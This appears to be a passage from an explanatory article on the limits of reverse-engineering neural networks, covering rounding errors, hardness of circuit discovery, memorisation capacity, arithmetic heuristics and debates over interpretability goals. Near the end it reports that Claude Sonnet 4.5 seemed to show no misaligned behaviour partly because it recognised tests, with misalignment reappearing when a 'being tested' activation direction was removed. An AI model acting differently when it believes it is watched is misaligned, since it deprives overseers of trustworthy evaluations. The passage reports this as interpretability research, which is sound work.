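Computers add another source of small errors, because they store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Neural networks often use numbers with fewer digits, which makes these errors larger. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, so a running total of 4,000 ones stops at 2,048. Adding the ones in two groups of 2,000 and then adding the two totals gives 4,000.

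Graphics processors add many terms in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and the number of inputs processed at once, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Even reordering a sum, which is all algebra could do with the neuron in the opening example, may slightly change the network's output.

This usually matters only when two possible answers have almost the same score. But a language model chooses one token after another, so a single change can alter all the text that follows. A program that uses only bits and small integers avoids the problem. A program that keeps the network's decimals has to specify the order of every addition to match the network exactly, and even then it matches only on machines that use that order.

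### How hard is the search?

Some of the difficulty would remain even with exact arithmetic and named variables. For example, checking a rule against a ReLU network is hard, as Wurm's result showed. Katz and others proved in their 2017 Reluplex paper that deciding whether any allowed input breaks the rule is NP-complete. A "yes" is easy to check given the right evidence, but no known method always finds that evidence quickly.

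The reason is that ReLU neurons can carry out logic. For inputs that are 0 or 1,

$$\text{NOT } x = 1 - x, \qquad x \text{ AND } y = \text{ReLU}(x + y - 1),$$

and we can build every other logical operation from these. To force an input between 0 and 1 to be a bit, we can require $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ to be 0. Any logical formula therefore translates into a network of similar size, and asking whether the network can output 1 is the same as asking whether the formula can be true, the standard NP-complete problem. *Hard to Explain* (2024) relies on a similar translation, from Boolean circuits to networks, to show how hard networks are to interpret.

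Finding the part of a network that matters is also hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this problem for feed-forward networks:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Fast |
| Find a circuit that gives the network's output on one input, and one neuron it can't do without | Fast |
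| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on every input | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, the harder class that also contains minimising a logical formula |

Even a search limited to small circuits can have too many candidates to check. A network of 10,000 neurons has about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ sets of ten neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, no method can avoid this kind of growth in running time in general, even if the network is shallow and the circuit is small. They also rule out several kinds of fast approximation to the smallest circuit.

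The second task in the table is fast because it requires so little. If we switch off the neurons one by one in a fixed order, the output is right at the start and, unless the task is trivial, wrong at the end, so at some point it must change from right to wrong. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neuron at that point is essential to the circuit that remains, but the circuit's other neurons may be useless.

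*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* has an example that shows how far such a circuit can be from the smallest one. Six components compute the following values, and the network combines them with XOR:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 0 |

The second and third components cancel, and so do the fourth and fifth, so the output is $x_2$. The first component alone would be enough. But a search that starts from the first three components and removes one at a time gets stuck, because removing any single component changes the output. The second and third have to be removed together. Another search might end with the second and fourth components, which together also give $x_2$. Neither works alone, but the pair is twice as large as necessary and describes a different calculation than the first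 component does.

### What worst-case results imply for trained networks

These results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. Any fast method must therefore sometimes miss the smallest circuit, return a wrong answer or return none. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular method, which removes one component at a time, is well suited to the easy version of the problem. They think this helps explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

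The results don't show that circuits are hard to find in any particular trained network, because a problem can be NP-complete even if most of its cases are easy. Solvers for logical formulas handle many large practical problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the NP-complete circuit problems into logic so that these solvers can be used. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is largely that existing methods give inconsistent or unfaithful results, which is fairly weak because the methods themselves could be at fault.

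*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* provides some evidence on the other side, since it verifies circuits from standard image networks. In those networks, tiny changes to the inputs broke the circuits found by ordinary sampling. The guarantees cover only limited regions of inputs, so they are consistent with it being hard to prove agreement on all inputs.

Being hard to verify is also different from being hard to read. The networks in the NP-completeness proof are translated logical formulas, so every neuron has a simple meaning, and a person could write the whole network out as readable code. But it is hard to work out whether that code can ever output 1. A single neuron with 1,000 unequal weights can be easy to verify but hard to read. If its inputs lie between 0 and 1, we can find its largest possible total by adding up the positive weights and the bias, but there may be no shorter way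 to describe what it does than to list the weights.

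## Does every trained network contain a short program?

A whole network's behaviour, like that of the neuron with 1,000 unequal weights, may have no short description. In that case, even a perfect decompiler that named every variable and removed every redundant term would return a program too long to read, and better notation would not help.

Most data can't be produced by a short program. There are $2^{1000}$ possible records of 1,000 coin flips, but fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one record. So for more than 99.9% of the records, no program is more than 10 bits shorter than the record itself. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, also follow no rule, so a program that gives 10,000 birthdays correctly has to contain them in some form. If a network can give them, any faithful program extracted from it must be long enough to contain them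 too.

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No procedure can compute this in general, so a failed search doesn't prove that a particular network has no short program.

### How much a language model can memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random tokens, which a model can only memorise. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token takes 11 bits to store, so a sequence takes 704. If a compressor that uses the trained model's predictions needs only 100 bits for a sequence, the model has memorised the other 604.

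As the researchers added data, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a weight or a bias). For a model with 7 billion parameters, this would be

$$7 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 25.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.15 \text{ GB}.$$

That is about a million pages, at one byte per character and 3,000 characters per page. The estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest model in this experiment had about 20 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) give lower estimates, the first from invented facts and the second from random labels.

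| Source | Data | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.15 GB |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented facts | 2 | 1.75 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.785 | 0.69 GB |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even 1.75 GB is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. At 16 bits per weight, the model's file takes 14 GB, so by any of these estimates most of the file isn't memorised data. Morris and colleagues found that increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%.

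These figures are for models filled with data that has no pattern, and nobody knows how much of a real model's capacity goes to facts with no shorter description. If such facts took up only 1% of the 3.15 GB, the program would still need about 10,000 pages to hold them.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less and got better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model that can't store every example has to find patterns that the examples share. By the same reasoning, a model that can store them all has less need to find a short program.

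### A short procedure beside a long table

A long program can still be useful if most of its length is a table. For example, this function says which of two capital cities is further north:

```
def further_north(a, b):
    return a if latitude[a] > latitude[b] else b
```

For 200 capitals, the table `latitude` has 200 rows. Without the function, we would need a separate answer for each of the 19,900 pairs of capitals. A person can read the function in seconds, check any row against an atlas, and correct a wrong row without changing the others. A theorem prover can show that the function always returns one of its two inputs, whatever is in the table.

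Extracting such a program from a network would require separating the rows, which superposition makes difficult. The network also has to contain a procedure, and the poor score of Astra's handwritten-digit networks suggests that some tasks depend mostly on data rather than on a procedure.

### Heuristics where an algorithm exists

A short program can add numbers, but a network that adds numbers may not use one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They used prompts such as `226 - 68 =`, with numbers small enough that each was a single token.

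To find the relevant parts, researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on another prompt, such as `21 + 17 =`, and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, are enough to produce it.

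Each of these neurons follows a rough rule. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when, for instance, a number is even or within a certain range. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one simple pattern.

Many rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results from 140 to 165. The only result that all three boost is 158, the right answer to `226 - 68`.

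Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons that matched a given pattern. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, they switched off 25 neurons per layer for each prompt, chosen because their patterns fit that prompt. This brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

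A complete table of sums up to 1,000 has 501,501 entries of about 10 bits each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would fit in about 1.4 million parameters, or 0.02% of Llama3-8B, so a lack of space doesn't explain why the model has no short algorithm.

A program made from these heuristics would need thousands of rules and the strength of each one. On average, the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' total contribution towards the right answer was slightly weaker. A list of rules without strengths therefore couldn't predict the model's mistakes.

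The evidence has some gaps. The researchers chose the patterns and counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with a pattern was above 60%, so the simple rules may describe many neurons only loosely. Switching neurons off also can't show that the rules alone would reproduce the model's answers. The digit-by-digit method taught in schools is harder for a model that reads 226 as one token, so models that read single digits may learn something closer to that method.

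Arithmetic may not be a special case. Nikankin and colleagues cite a study that found many heuristics in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The transformers that Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile failed on longer inputs, and the researchers suspect that these models use more entangled mechanisms than a short program.

### Different programs for the same task

Even when a network contains a short program, it may not be the one a reader expects. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier research had found a network that uses the Clock algorithm, which places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. In this example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

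Similar networks often use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead. The average of 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, on the line from 1 to 7, as does the average of any other pair that adds up to 2, such as 3 and 11. The network therefore has to work out which line the average is on. This is difficult when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their average is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and copies that arrange the numbers differently can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can cause a sharp switch between the two algorithms.

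*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify a number from 0 to 11. For example, only 2 leaves a remainder of 2 after both divisions. The networks do something similar with approximate remainders. In a Pizza network that works with 59 numbers instead of 12, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it. Several groups of such neurons together identify the answer. Whether the Clock and Pizza networks run the same program therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

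Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks have equivalent interpretations without knowing either program. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. In practice, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, and check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 1 means the two networks can't be distinguished by their activations, and 0 means they always can.

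They tried this on a task with a known answer, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six correct programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits in them. If a small model and a large one are equivalent on a task, researchers could study the small one instead. But this test relied on those earlier studies to identify the parts that don't matter, so it still required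 finding a circuit.

The choice between equivalent programs matters when the inputs change. A program that only looks for duplicates is correct as long as every number is between 1 and 10. If someone replaces the 10 with an 11, that program still accepts the list, but a program that sorts the list and compares it with 1 to 10 rejects it. We have to know which program the network resembles to predict what it would do with such a list.

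### Is full reverse engineering the right aim?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to understand. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares experiments on behaviour to debugging with print statements, each of which reveals only a little, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Understanding the mechanism is most valuable when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. He also expects understanding to carry over to future systems better than a fix that works for unknown reasons.

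As a sign of progress, Gao compares the sizes of two kinds of circuit. The one that researchers found in 2022 for the John and Mary sentences has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. In weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. But he acknowledges that training new models to be readable is different from interpreting existing ones.

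One commenter replies that no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. Researchers could settle for good but uncertain arguments, but that aim is hard to tell apart from the more modest alternative. Gao's essay argues that the field can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding, because every current method scores zero on the strictest tests. This argument does not show that full understanding is achievable.

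Very small networks are a useful test of the ambitious view. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters trained on algorithmic tasks. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Stored facts can't be the main obstacle to understanding these networks, because even the largest takes up less than 6 kilobytes at 32 bits per parameter and could memorise only about 630 bytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. *AlgZoo* argues that researchers will probably need to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand a large language model.

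Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up full reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), from the team, argues that partial understanding is already useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour appeared to have dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations related to being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%, a result they obtained without anything close to a program for the network.

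The team recommends judging methods by practical tests of this kind. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and says that lowering their reconstruction error revealed little about their practical uses.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that these tests compare interpretability with methods that never look inside the network. Research that wins the comparison then survives, even if it explains nothing. Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a test can itself require understanding. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it. But the second group can find that goal without explaining how the rest of the network works.

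Part of the disagreement is about how soon research should produce results. Nanda's team wants useful results within about ten years, and especially values those that come within two to five. One supporter of the ambitious approach calls a project promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't say that work on it should stop.

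In a 2023 post about "giant inscrutable matrices", the blogger 1a3orn argued that matrices may be no harder to understand than any other form of equally capable system. The description-length argument supports this for facts, since a hand-written system with the same knowledge would need as many gigabytes. It might also need millions of rules and exceptions, each with its own structure. Matrices, by contrast, have a uniform structure, so one method, such as switching off neurons, works throughout the network.

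The weight-sparse transformers are evidence against this view, because their circuits were much smaller than those of equally capable dense models. But they needed far more computation, so dense matrices may be the most readable form that is practical for the largest models. Nanda's team sees no sign that the alternatives will become efficient enough to use at that scale.
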